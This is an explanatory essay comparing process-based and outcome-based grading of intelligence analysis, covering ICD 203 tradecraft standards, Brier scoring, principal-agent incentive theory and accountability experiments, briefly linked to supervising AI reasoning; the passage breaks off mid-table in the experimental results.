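# Grading Analysis by Process or by Outcome, and What It Means for Supervising AI

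## How analytic work is graded

Governments and companies pay analysts to work out what is happening and what will probably happen next. An evaluator can judge their work in two ways. Process grading means judging how the analyst did and argued the work, regardless of what happened afterwards. Outcome grading means judging whether the work's forecasts matched events. Developers who train AI models face a similar choice. They can give a model feedback on the steps of its reasoning, which is called process supervision, or only on its final answer, which is called outcome supervision.

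An invented example shows how much the two grades can differ. On 1 March an analyst writes a two-page intelligence report, without a map, on a trade dispute between two countries, Arvenia and Tolsk. Her main judgment is that Arvenia will likely (75%) close the Kessel border crossing to commercial trucks before 1 July. She relies on an intercepted order to customs staff, satellite pictures of new barriers, and one informant, whose knowledge of cabinet discussions she describes as second-hand. She marks which statements are reporting and which are her inference. She gives two sentences to the possibility that the barriers are for road repairs. She also mentions that in January her office put the odds of closure at roughly even.

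A process grader can mark this report on 2 March. The grader would find it good overall, with candid sourcing and an argument that is easy to follow, though the road repair deserved more thought and a map would have helped. An outcome grader has to wait until the crossing closes or July arrives. The 75% forecast earns a good score if Arvenia shuts the crossing on 12 May and a bad one if trucks are still getting through on 1 July. Neither result changes the process grade. A colleague who wrote only "Kessel, 75%" would get the same outcome grade as the analyst who wrote two pages.

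### Where the official standards came from

In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the rules for process grading. It applies to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the other federal bodies that make up the intelligence community. The directive came about because the agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes in a joint estimate issued in October 2002. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, several inquiries put the blame mainly on the agencies and called for reform of how analysts work.

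Congress responded in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. It had the 9/11 Commission's report, published that July, and, on Iraq, the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 inquiry. The presidential commission on Iraq's weapons did not publish its report until March 2005, after the act had become law. The usual account, which Riehle (2025) follows in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, mistakenly has both commissions reporting before Congress acted.

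The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies. It gave the new director 180 days to make someone responsible for the quality of finished analysis, a duty now codified in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. Congress also said reviewers should check that analysts properly describe their sources and express uncertainty, keep intelligence separate from their own assumptions and, where appropriate, include alternative analyses. Those four checks became the first tradecraft standards. ODNI expanded them to eight when it issued ICD 203 in 2007 and to nine when it revised the directive in 2015, as Bishop (2024) recounts in *Benchmarking Best Practices*.

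The idea of grading intelligence reports was by then at least thirty years old. Marchio, in *Review of National Intelligence*, describes a thirteen-person Product Review Division that began reading finished intelligence systematically in late 1974. In one of its first summaries, the division called more than half of 99 short reports "marginal" or "filler". Its deputy chief had already warned that its staff were "about as welcome in some quarters as tax collectors", and the journal that published their evaluations closed in 1976 after three issues. Marchio, who later worked in ODNI's own evaluation office, writes that his colleagues there met the same resistance and the same questions about their qualifications, even though a law backed their work.

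Some scholars doubt that reports were the right thing to fix. Marcoci and colleagues review an argument, going back to the political scientist Richard Betts in 1978, that the decision makers who read the analysis usually made the worst errors in famous intelligence failures. If so, reports with higher grades might have changed little in 2001 or 2002. Other critics think the standards are too obvious to teach anyone much. Marcoci and colleagues don't settle who was to blame. They argue only that analysts do make errors and that a rulebook might catch some of them.

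### The nine tradecraft standards

The current text of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards. Analysts know these standards by one-word nicknames. The last column below shows the marks a grader might give the Kessel report, from 0 for poor to 3 for excellent.

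| Standard | What the analyst should do | Kessel report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | Describe the sources and methods and how far to trust them | 3 |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely the main judgments are, how firm their basis is, and why | 2: little on what would change the odds |
| 3. Distinguishing | Keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgments | 3 |
| 4. Alternatives | Weigh other plausible explanations and outcomes | 1: one alternative, quickly dismissed |
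| 5. Relevance | Address what matters to the reader and what follows from it | 2 |
| 6. Logic | Lead with the main message and support it with evidence and coherent reasoning | 3 |
| 7. Consistency | Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones | 2: notes the change since January, hardly explains it |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, and make them clearly | No mark |
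| 9. Visual | Use maps, charts or pictures where they help | 0: no map |

The uncertainty standard has the most detailed rules. Analysts must separate likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the evidence and logic behind the judgment, and they may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must express likelihood using a fixed vocabulary of seven steps. "Almost no chance" covers 1 to 5%, "roughly even chance" covers 45 to 55%, "likely" covers 55 to 80%, and "almost certain" covers 95 to 99%. The Kessel analyst's 75% therefore counts as "likely", and most official reports would have given only the word, without the number.

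### How ODNI marks a report

ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards group grades a random sample of the agencies' reports each year and sends Congress a summary. Two graders mark a report separately on the 0 to 3 scale, then talk until they agree on each mark, and a third grader reviews the result. They also write comments to justify the marks. The rating guide is not public. Outsiders know the procedure largely from van Gelder's *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), for which he worked with a copy of the 26-page guide. Riehle, a former US counterintelligence analyst, cites van Gelder for the steps, so the two accounts count as roughly one source. Bishop, who works inside the system, separately confirms the four-point scale and the sampling of every agency.

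Each agency runs a similar programme. According to Riehle, a board at the Defense Intelligence Agency picks reports at random every six months and gives each to two analysts from a different division, who have usually never seen it and may know little about the subject. The agency publishes the scores internally only as totals, to show where training is weak, and does not give them to the individual authors. The grading therefore puts less pressure on each analyst than one might expect. Supervisors appraise analysts separately each year.

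It is unclear how to combine the eight marks into one score. The Kessel report has 16 of a possible 24 points, but van Gelder found nothing in the guide on whether graders should add the marks. A plain sum counts a missing map as heavily as a failure of logic, so a report with serious reasoning errors could still do well by collecting points elsewhere. Multiplying the marks would penalize bad reasoning, but it would also give the Kessel report zero because it has no map. Weights would help if people could agree on them. Reporting the eight marks separately avoids the problem, but managers will want a single number.

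Officials say the marks have gone up. Robert Cardillo, then in charge of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported steady improvement in 2010, and Bishop reports the same for the intelligence community as a whole. This is decent evidence that analysts have learned to write to the standards, but very weak evidence that their forecasts have improved, because graders normally leave out the one standard that mentions accuracy.

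ODNI's graders mark reports on all nine standards except the eighth, which is accuracy. Riehle explains that they skip it because accuracy is so difficult to determine, and they have tested it only when somebody asked. Agencies on both sides of the Atlantic have tried to score their own past judgments since the 1950s, with mixed success. The guide that van Gelder describes rates standard 8 as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned" instead of using the usual numbers. These levels describe how the analyst worded a judgment, not whether it came true.

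The wording of the standard also favors grading by process. ODNI tells analysts to make the best judgments they can on the information they have, and not to avoid hard ones for fear of being wrong. An analyst could do both and still be mistaken. But ODNI also asks analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an event precisely enough that someone could check the judgment later, which grading by outcome requires.

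### Scoring forecasts against events

Outcome grading starts with a resolvable question, one that has a definite answer by a definite date. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, a 2011 paper by Tetlock and Mellers, two psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a check called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Tensions between Arvenia and Tolsk may rise" fails badly. The Kessel forecast nearly passes, but the clairvoyant might ask whether a two-hour closure for a bomb scare counts. A forecasting tournament, in which many people answer the same questions for a score, would add something like "for at least 48 hours, according to Arvenian customs".

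The forecast also needs a number, because psychologists have repeatedly found that readers take words such as "might" and "possibly" to mean very different probabilities. ODNI's fixed vocabulary reduces this variation but does not remove it, since "likely" still covers 55% to 80%.

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Researchers use two forms of the score, so comparing figures from different studies requires knowing which form each study used.

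The single-event form looks only at the probability of the event itself and runs from 0 to 1. If the Kessel crossing closes, the 75% forecast scores

(0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625

and if it stays open the score is (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625.

The two-option form adds up the squared gaps for both answers, "closes" and "stays open", and runs from 0 to 2. The analyst gave 75% to one and, by implication, 25% to the other, so if the crossing closes she scores

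(0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

and if it stays open she scores 1.125. On yes-or-no questions the two-option score is always double the single-event score. The trap is that the same figure means different things. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything averages 0.25 in the single-event form and 0.5 in the two-option form, so an average of 0.25 is the mark of someone who knows nothing in one and respectable work in the other.

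Without a stated probability, an analyst's score depends on how the grader interprets her words. If the analyst had written only "likely", an outcome grader could have read it as 55% or as 80%. Because the crossing closed, her single-event score would have been 0.2025 on the first reading and 0.04 on the second, a fivefold difference.

Calibration, a related idea, is the match between the probabilities an analyst states and how often the events happen. It applies only to a batch of forecasts. If a well-calibrated analyst gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty of them happen. People are often overconfident, meaning that fewer than 80% of the events they give an 80% chance actually happen. Tetlock and Mellers list weather forecasters and racetrack handicappers among the few well-calibrated groups.

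Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose crossings like Kessel close in 30% of disputes. An analyst who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but tells her readers nothing about which crossings will close. Her average single-event Brier score is 0.21. Another analyst gives some disputes a 90% chance of closure and the rest 10%, and the crossings close at those rates. She is just as well calibrated, and her average score is 0.09. The second analyst has better discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination.

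Intelligence agencies have long resisted putting numbers on their forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers examine the official reasons, including that numbers would suggest more rigour than the analyst intends and that words suit uncertain judgments better. They dismiss both, since an analyst who means "somewhere between 10% and 70%" can write that. They take more seriously the objection that agencies forecast unique events, which have no record of past frequencies. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If an event forecast at 75% doesn't happen, the analyst may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in four. Tetlock and Mellers propose scoring many well-defined forecasts over a long period, because a pattern across hundreds of unique events can still show who is overconfident and which training helps.

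Blame is a crude form of outcome grading that agencies already face. After a missed attack, critics punish the agencies for failing to warn, so the agencies warn more readily, raise false alarms, are criticised for those, and become cautious again. The paper calls this "accountability ping-pong". In its terms, two forecasters can be equally good at telling stable regimes from unstable ones and still make opposite mistakes, because one dreads misses and the other dreads false alarms. Blame pushes a forecaster from one kind of mistake towards the other without changing the underlying skill. It also gives agencies a good reason to write estimates so hedged that no event could contradict them. Scoring a large set of numerical forecasts, counting both false alarms and misses, is meant to avoid these problems.

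### What has to hold for process grades to predict accuracy

ODNI grades the process of analysis and mostly does not grade its accuracy, yet the purpose of grading was to reduce failures like those of 2001 and 2002. Marcoci and colleagues identify three assumptions that link the grades to that purpose.

Grading must first be consistent, meaning that different graders apply the standards in the same way. If one pair of graders gives the Kessel report 16 points and another pair gives it 9, the mark depends on who graded it. Standards written in ordinary language allow this because graders can interpret them differently. They can disagree, for example, about whether two sentences on a road repair count as a proper treatment of alternatives.

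The standards must also capture the key elements of good reasoning. Graders could agree perfectly while measuring something else, such as tidy layout or expected phrases. The researchers see some reason to worry about this. ICD 203 requires analysts to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, and agencies have met this requirement with a set of structured exercises, such as breaking a big judgment into smaller ones. The researchers cite a review of twelve such techniques by Stephen Coulthart, who found that scholars had studied only six of them, and only three in credible studies. Only one of those three had worked consistently, so an analyst can earn credit for using a technique that nobody has shown to help.

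The final assumption is that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. This is an empirical claim, even if it sounds obvious, and it could be false or only weakly true. If a question is close to unpredictable, careful and careless analysts will do about equally well. Decisive information may also be missing from everyone's files, in which case the careful analyst reasons soundly to the wrong answer. Marcoci and colleagues ran experiments on the first two assumptions and left this one for later work. They found a remark by the historian Richard Immerman that a small set of studies seemed to show outstanding tradecraft and accuracy going together, but they had no access to the studies, so it is hard to give the remark much weight.

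Tetlock and Mellers had already noticed the same gap. The intelligence community, they wrote, had made a "massive institutional bet" that analysts who conform to its process standards will be more accurate. They were writing about the guidelines managers use to appraise analysts, but ODNI's sampling of reports rests on the same assumption. They also pointed out that the agencies could test it. Supervisors rate analysts on their process year after year, and the same analysts make judgments about the future. If the agencies turned those judgments into forecasts that could be scored, they would have perhaps the largest collection of data anywhere on whether process ratings match accuracy. If the assumption is right, the two should be positively correlated.

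A weak correlation between process marks and accuracy would be harder to interpret. The psychologists warn that managers may give high process marks to analysts whose opinions they share. In that case, the theory that good reasoning improves accuracy could be right even though the marks are wrong. A correlation near zero would be bad for the agencies either way, but they could not tell from it alone whether to retrain the graders, rewrite the standards or stop expecting good reasoning to improve accuracy much.

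## What statistics and incentive theory predict about the two grades

A weak correlation between process marks and accuracy could also come from noise in the accuracy scores. Luck has a large effect on any score based on a few events, so even perfect process marks might correlate only weakly with it.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Outcome grading works only if forecasters report what they believe. A score is a proper scoring rule if forecasters get their best expected score by doing so. The Brier score is proper, and the proof is short. Suppose the Kessel analyst believes that the crossing will close with probability p, and she reports q. In the single-event form she scores (q − 1)² if it closes and q² if it stays open. By her own lights, her expected score is

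p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report has no effect on the last term, p(1 − p). The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she gets the lowest expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 75%, reporting 75% gives her an expected score of 0.1875, and reporting 60% gives her 0.21.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the grader used the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. An analyst who believes an event is 75% likely would expect a gap of 0.375 if she reported 75% and only 0.25 if she reported 100%, so she would have an incentive to exaggerate.

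Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale. Forecasting sites still use different scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes more.

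### How many forecasts it takes to tell two analysts apart

Suppose two analysts forecast the same events, each with a true probability of 0.7. Analyst A always says 0.7 and analyst B always says 0.6. A is the better forecaster, but B scores better whenever an event doesn't happen.

| | Chance | A's score | B's score | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
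| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

The expected gap is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question in A's favor. The gap's standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, so on a single question luck is about nine times as large as the difference in skill.

Averaging over n independent questions shrinks the standard error to 0.092/√n. Researchers commonly want a gap of at least two standard errors before they treat it as real. The expected gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors at about 340 questions. An analyst who makes one scorable forecast a week would need six and a half years to reach that number. Even then, the observed gap would have about a 50% chance of passing the test, because it varies around 0.01. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 680 questions.

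A short record can easily rank the wrong analyst first. A beats B only if more than 65% of the events happen. After 20 questions, B is ahead 23% of the time and the two are tied 16% of the time. After 100 questions, B is still ahead 12% of the time.

Outcome grading detects large differences much faster than small ones. If A reports the true probability p and B is off by d, separating them by two standard errors takes 16p(1 − p)/d² questions. A colleague who answers 50% to everything is off by 0.2 here, so detecting the difference takes 84 questions.

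These figures assume that both analysts answer the same questions. If A and B forecast different events, each with a 0.7 probability, luck no longer affects both scores equally, and each analyst needs about 1,680 questions. An agency would usually face this harder case, because one analyst covers Arvenia and another covers shipping. Their questions would also differ in difficulty. And ten forecasts about one trade dispute may all depend on a single cabinet decision, so together they may provide little more information than one.

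More questions will not fix every problem. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list seven common objections to accuracy scores, several of which describe errors that don't average out. If the Kessel report prompts diplomats to step in and keep the crossing open, the analyst gets a bad score for a useful warning. If she forecasts the effects of sanctions that her government then doesn't impose, nobody can score the forecast. She may also overstate a danger on purpose because missing it would do so much harm. Tetlock and Mellers report the reply that a rough measure with known limits is far better than none. That reply answers the problem of luck well, but it is weaker on useful warnings, since an analyst whose warnings regularly change policy would look worse every year.

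### Outcome bias

Managers rarely have 340 forecasts, and they may judge an analyst by one memorable success or failure. Someone shows outcome bias if the result of a decision changes their rating of it even though they already know everything the decision maker knew.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for this bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average rating was 0.70 higher when the outcome was good. Of the last eight students, who were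 also asked whether results should count, seven said no but still showed the bias.

The students may have suspected that the physicians knew something more. To rule this out, another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. On average, they rated taking an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost. The result of the rejected option also affected the ratings. They rated choosing the certain $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

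The bias also affected whom people would trust. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose card decks for both of them. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a loss, which suggests that the unknown deck is a poor one, than after a win, so the losing classmate was the better decision maker. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

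The early experiments were small and used students. A preregistered replication of the first one, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the effect again with 692 people recruited online. It also showed successes and failures to different people, so no one could compare the two versions of a case.

Outcome bias is a particular problem for process grading. A grader who reads the Kessel report on 2 July, with trucks still crossing the border, may well judge the two sentences on road repairs much more harshly than a grader who read them in March. Baron and Hershey found some evidence for this mechanism. In some cases, a bad result made people give more weight to the arguments against the decision. Agencies could avoid the problem by grading reports before the outcome is known or by hiding it from graders. Researchers need the same precaution, since the process marks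 of graders who know what happened will agree with accuracy partly because the outcome influenced the marks.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A supervisor who sees only a finished report can't tell which files the analyst skipped, so a bad miss is a reason to ask. Economists have studied in some detail how much weight to give such a miss.

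### The informativeness principle

Economists analyze this as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent, such as an employee, whose effort she cannot see. She sees only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) concluded that an additional signal, such as a supervisor's impression, is worth using if and only if it adds information about the agent's effort beyond what the principal already has. This is known as the informativeness principle.

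In symbols, let e be effort, x the result and y the extra signal. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability splits as

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

since y then depends on effort only through x, and anyone who knows x learns nothing more about e from y.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. Sometimes the machine stops because of a part he doesn't service. He has no control over that part, but his employer should still find out which part failed, because this helps separate his work from his luck. The employer should pay him more if a part he doesn't service caused the failure than if one of his own parts did. By contrast, Holmström explains that when a customer's precautions affect only the chance of a burglary and not how much the thieves take, an insurer should charge a fixed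 deductible and ignore the size of the loss, which carries no further information about how careful the customer was.

Holmström proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. His proof relies on a mathematical shortcut that checks only whether small changes in effort would benefit the agent. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) study his result without that shortcut in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*.

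For analysts, this is an argument for hybrid grading, which combines a process score and an outcome score. Both scores contain information about how well someone worked, and neither makes the other redundant unless the forecasting record is very long or the process grader sees nearly everything. If the errors in the two scores are independent and average zero, the best combination weights each score by the inverse of its variance. Suppose, for illustration, that one process mark is as informative as 100 resolved forecasts. The outcome score should then get 9% of the weight after 10 forecasts, half after 100 and 91% after 1,000.

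The assumption that errors average out is doubtful for process marks. Adding graders does not help if the standards reward the wrong things, whereas scoring more forecasts does reduce the effect of luck on the outcome grade. Collecting the scores also takes time, because reviewers have to read reports and analysts have to write scorable questions.

The principle also applies to difficulty and delay. Comparing people who faced the same conditions filters out shared luck, which is why A and B needed 340 questions when they answered the same ones, but 1,680 when they answered different ones. Holmström warns, though, that ranking colleagues against each other can damage cooperation. He also shows that pay should depend on information that arrives late when that information is valuable, and suggests that companies make executives wait longer before selling their stock options. An agency could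 similarly grade a report's process now and add the outcome score when the events resolve.

Noise does affect how strong the reward should be. In a standard version of the model, the best share of each extra unit of output to pay the agent is

α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ measures how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. If r and c″ are both 1, raising the variance from 1 to 9 cuts the best share from a half to a tenth. Tetlock and Mellers infer that analysts in an unpredictable field should prefer a fixed salary for following good process over bonuses for accuracy. They find the government's interest less clear. It wants to pay for skill rather than luck, but the more unpredictable the world is, the more tempting it becomes to pass responsibility for mistakes down to the analysts.

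### What happens to the work nobody measures

The models so far assume that the agent has only one kind of effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) allows for several kinds that compete for the agent's time. Its main example is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The fear is justified in the model, where rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

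In one version, a builder divides his time between finishing on schedule, which the customer can measure, and courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour on detail, so he moves all his hours to speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the customer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus, so a builder on a fixed wage is happy to divide that time as the customer asks.

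Holmström and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding what can be measured when effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. Much of the disagreement about grading analysts is about whether this happens. Looking for alternative explanations may earn an analyst a better process mark and also improve the forecast, or it may just produce a paragraph for the grader and take an hour away from checking the informant.

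Both grades leave out part of the job. A Brier score covers only questions with clear answers, so it gives no credit for a good explanation of why Arvenia and Tolsk are quarrelling. A process mark covers only what is visible on the page. Holmström also considers measures that the agent can raise through useless effort. Suppose measured output is e₁ + e₂, but the employer values only e₁. If each kind of effort costs the agent half its square, an agent rewarded α per unit supplies α of both. The employer and agent together gain α − α², which is highest at α = 1/2. The best reward would be 1 if useless effort were impossible, so allowing it halves the best reward even though the measure contains no luck.

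His real example is Wells Fargo, where some branch managers under daily sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties and the loss of much of its reputation.

One remedy is to keep the rewards weak. Another, which Holmström and Milgrom derive from their model, is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An agency could score a separate team of forecasters on accuracy and grade its report writers on process, though it would lose any benefit from having one person do both jobs.

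The model has some support outside intelligence analysis. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies in which the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation, and it comes from a business where managers can at least count sales.

### When each grade should do best

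Together these results suggest when to rely on each grade.

| Condition | Favors process grading | Favors outcome grading |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Luck largely decides events | Skill has a clear effect on results |
| Delay | Events take years to resolve | Events resolve in days or weeks |
| Number of questions | Few, or closely related | Hundreds, answered by many people |
| Knowledge of good practice | Tested methods exist | Nobody knows which methods work |

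Knowledge of good practice matters because process grading can only enforce methods that someone has already written down. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014), Patil, Vieider and Tetlock argue that process grading favors control and consistency, while outcome grading favors innovation. But analysts graded on process may keep following a rule that has stopped working, because following it protects them if things go wrong. Analysts graded on outcomes may find a better method but never record it, so nobody else can copy it.

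Outcome grading suits forecasting tournaments because they have many questions that resolve quickly and that everyone answers. Intelligence agencies often have few questions, and these take a long time to resolve. That favors process grading, but Coulthart's review of structured techniques suggests that good practice is poorly known. It is also unknown how predictable the agencies' subjects are. Tetlock and Mellers note that if analysts already forecast about as well as the evidence allows, more pressure for accuracy will mostly change which mistakes they make.

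Hybrid grading is the natural choice for such mixed conditions, but how an agency combines the scores matters. Patil and colleagues warn that people with competing goals often concentrate on one and neglect the other. Instead of adding the scores, an agency could use process as a limit. Some banks let traders profit from good results only within set risk limits, and a trader who makes too much money by breaking them can lose his job. An agency could similarly require honest sourcing from everyone and reward accuracy among those who comply. Tetlock and Mellers conclude that theory can't settle the choice and that agencies should experiment with hybrids.

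### Predictions to test

Even if good reasoning improves accuracy a great deal, most studies should find only a modest correlation between the two grades. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in process marks and accuracy scores that reflect real differences between analysts. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and half the variation in process marks comes from who did the grading. Suppose also that analysts' true average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and that luck is as large as in the example of A and B. The observed correlation would then be about 0.16 in a study with 20 questions and about 0.32 in one with 340. A small correlation in a short study is therefore weak evidence against the tradecraft standards, but a correlation near zero in a long study with consistent graders would be much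 stronger evidence.

The theory also makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- Process marks should agree with accuracy more closely when graders already know what happened. If hiding the results makes the agreement disappear, outcome bias was producing it.
- Adding process marks to past Brier scores should improve predictions of an analyst's future accuracy, especially for analysts with short records. If it doesn't, the marks contain no extra information about skill at forecasting.
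- People graded on process should do more of whatever the graders reward. Their forecasts should improve only if those practices help, so a poor set of standards could raise marks for years without any gain in accuracy.
- People graded on outcomes should forecast better on the scored questions, provided that there is room to improve. Whether their written reasoning gets worse depends on whether explaining a forecast helps the forecaster or just takes up time.
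- Stronger rewards should produce more distortion under either grade, and most of it should appear in the parts of the job that the grade leaves out.

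## Experiments that held forecasters to process or to accuracy

Psychologists have tested some of these predictions by randomly assigning people to be graded on process or on outcome, conditions they call process accountability and outcome accountability. In a typical experiment, people in the process group expect to explain how they reached their judgments, while people in the outcome group expect to be graded only on accuracy.

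### Laboratory studies

Most laboratory comparisons have favored process grading. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge the attitudes of others. According to a 2014 review by Patil and colleagues, those who had to justify their process gave better-calibrated probabilities. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued that outcome grading adds stress and offers no guidance. The claim about stress has little support. In the Erasmus University Rotterdam dissertation *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga knew of only one study that had measured stress, and its participants reported similar levels under both kinds of grading.

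In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) report three experiments showing that the advantage of process grading also depends on the task. People predicted a quantity from several clues. In the simpler tasks, each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, regardless of the other clues. For example, new barriers at a border might add 20 points to the chance of closure, and an order to customs staff might add 30. Process grading consistently improved these judgments. In the more complex tasks, the clues interacted, as they would if barriers mattered only when customs staff also had orders, and the advantage disappeared. De Langhe and colleagues concluded that process grading helps people weigh clues one at a time but doesn't help them recognize a situation from similar past cases.

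Accountability can even make predictions worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that irrelevant details diluted people's predictions more when they had to justify them. An analyst who has to justify a 75% forecast about the Kessel crossing might drift towards 50% after learning the age of Arvenia's customs chief, although his age has no bearing on the crossing.

These experiments are a poor guide to intelligence work. Most took a single session, so participants had no time to learn from mistakes. Chance played little part in the results, and the researchers usually knew the right answer and the best way to reach it. Patil and colleagues add that people in the process groups rarely knew what their evaluators considered good reasoning. People who must satisfy an evaluator without knowing what that evaluator wants tend to think carefully and consider several sides. But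 American intelligence analysts have nine published standards and can simply write to them. The process groups may also have been treated more kindly, since many expected an interview about their thinking, while the outcome groups often got only a bonus scheme.

### Ten months of forecasting under three grades

A much longer experiment gave the opposite result. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to process, outcome or hybrid grading in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The tournament ran from August 2014 to June 2015 and had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. Forecasters could write rationales and change their probabilities until a question resolved. About two-thirds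 worked in teams and the rest alone, but the effect of the grading did not differ significantly between the two groups.

All three groups first took the same 90-minute online course, which taught ten guidelines under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The table below applies them to the Kessel forecast.

| | Guideline | A question it might prompt about Kessel |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: start from how often similar events happen | How often do trade disputes close a crossing? |
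| H | Hunt for information | What are truck drivers in the area reporting? |
| A | Adjust for news and the passage of time | It is June and trucks still cross, so is 75% too high? |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models | Do falling trade volumes predict closures? |
| P | Post-mortems on past forecasts | What went wrong in the last border forecast? |
| S | Select where to put effort | Would another day on this question help? |
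| K | Know the power players | Which ministers want the crossing closed? |
| N | Norms and protocols | Does a treaty require notice of closure? |
| O | Other perspectives, such as popular movements | Could protests force the government's hand? |
| W | Wildcards: allow for the unpredictable | What could upset the forecast altogether? |

The CHAMPS KNOW guidelines concern how to arrive at a probability, while ODNI's tradecraft standards mostly concern how an analyst presents an argument to a reader. CHAMPS KNOW also had a better record than most of the structured techniques that agencies use, because the team had found in earlier years of the tournament that the training improved accuracy. The experiment therefore tested process grading with a fairly good set of rules.

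The researchers told the outcome group to maximize accuracy by any method they liked. They told the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, and that bad luck on a question could not hurt their scores. The hybrid group's grade gave equal weight to process and accuracy.

The process score ran from 0 to 100 and had two halves. For the first half, the researchers searched three years of tournament data for behaviors that went with accuracy. They settled on four:

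- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many links their rationales contained
- how often they clicked on news stories on the site
- how many "key comments" they wrote, meaning rationales they had picked out as their most useful

These four counted equally, with some extra measures for people in teams. The lowest scorer received 0 and the highest 50. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which behaviors counted, so they could not easily change their behavior just to raise their scores.

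The second half came from other forecasters who had taken the training but were not competing with the writers. They marked each key comment from 1 to 5, based on how useful it was for their own forecasts and how insightfully the writer had applied the guidelines. They did not see who had written the comment or what probability the writer had given. An average of nearly eleven people rated each comment, compared with the two who first mark an ODNI report. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters.

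### Which group forecast best

Chang and colleagues averaged each group's probabilities every day and scored the averages on 135 of the questions. They used the two-option Brier score, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.5.

| Grade | Forecasters | Brier score of the averaged forecasts | Rationale views that led a reader to update | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 609 | 0.330 | 10.6% | 80% |
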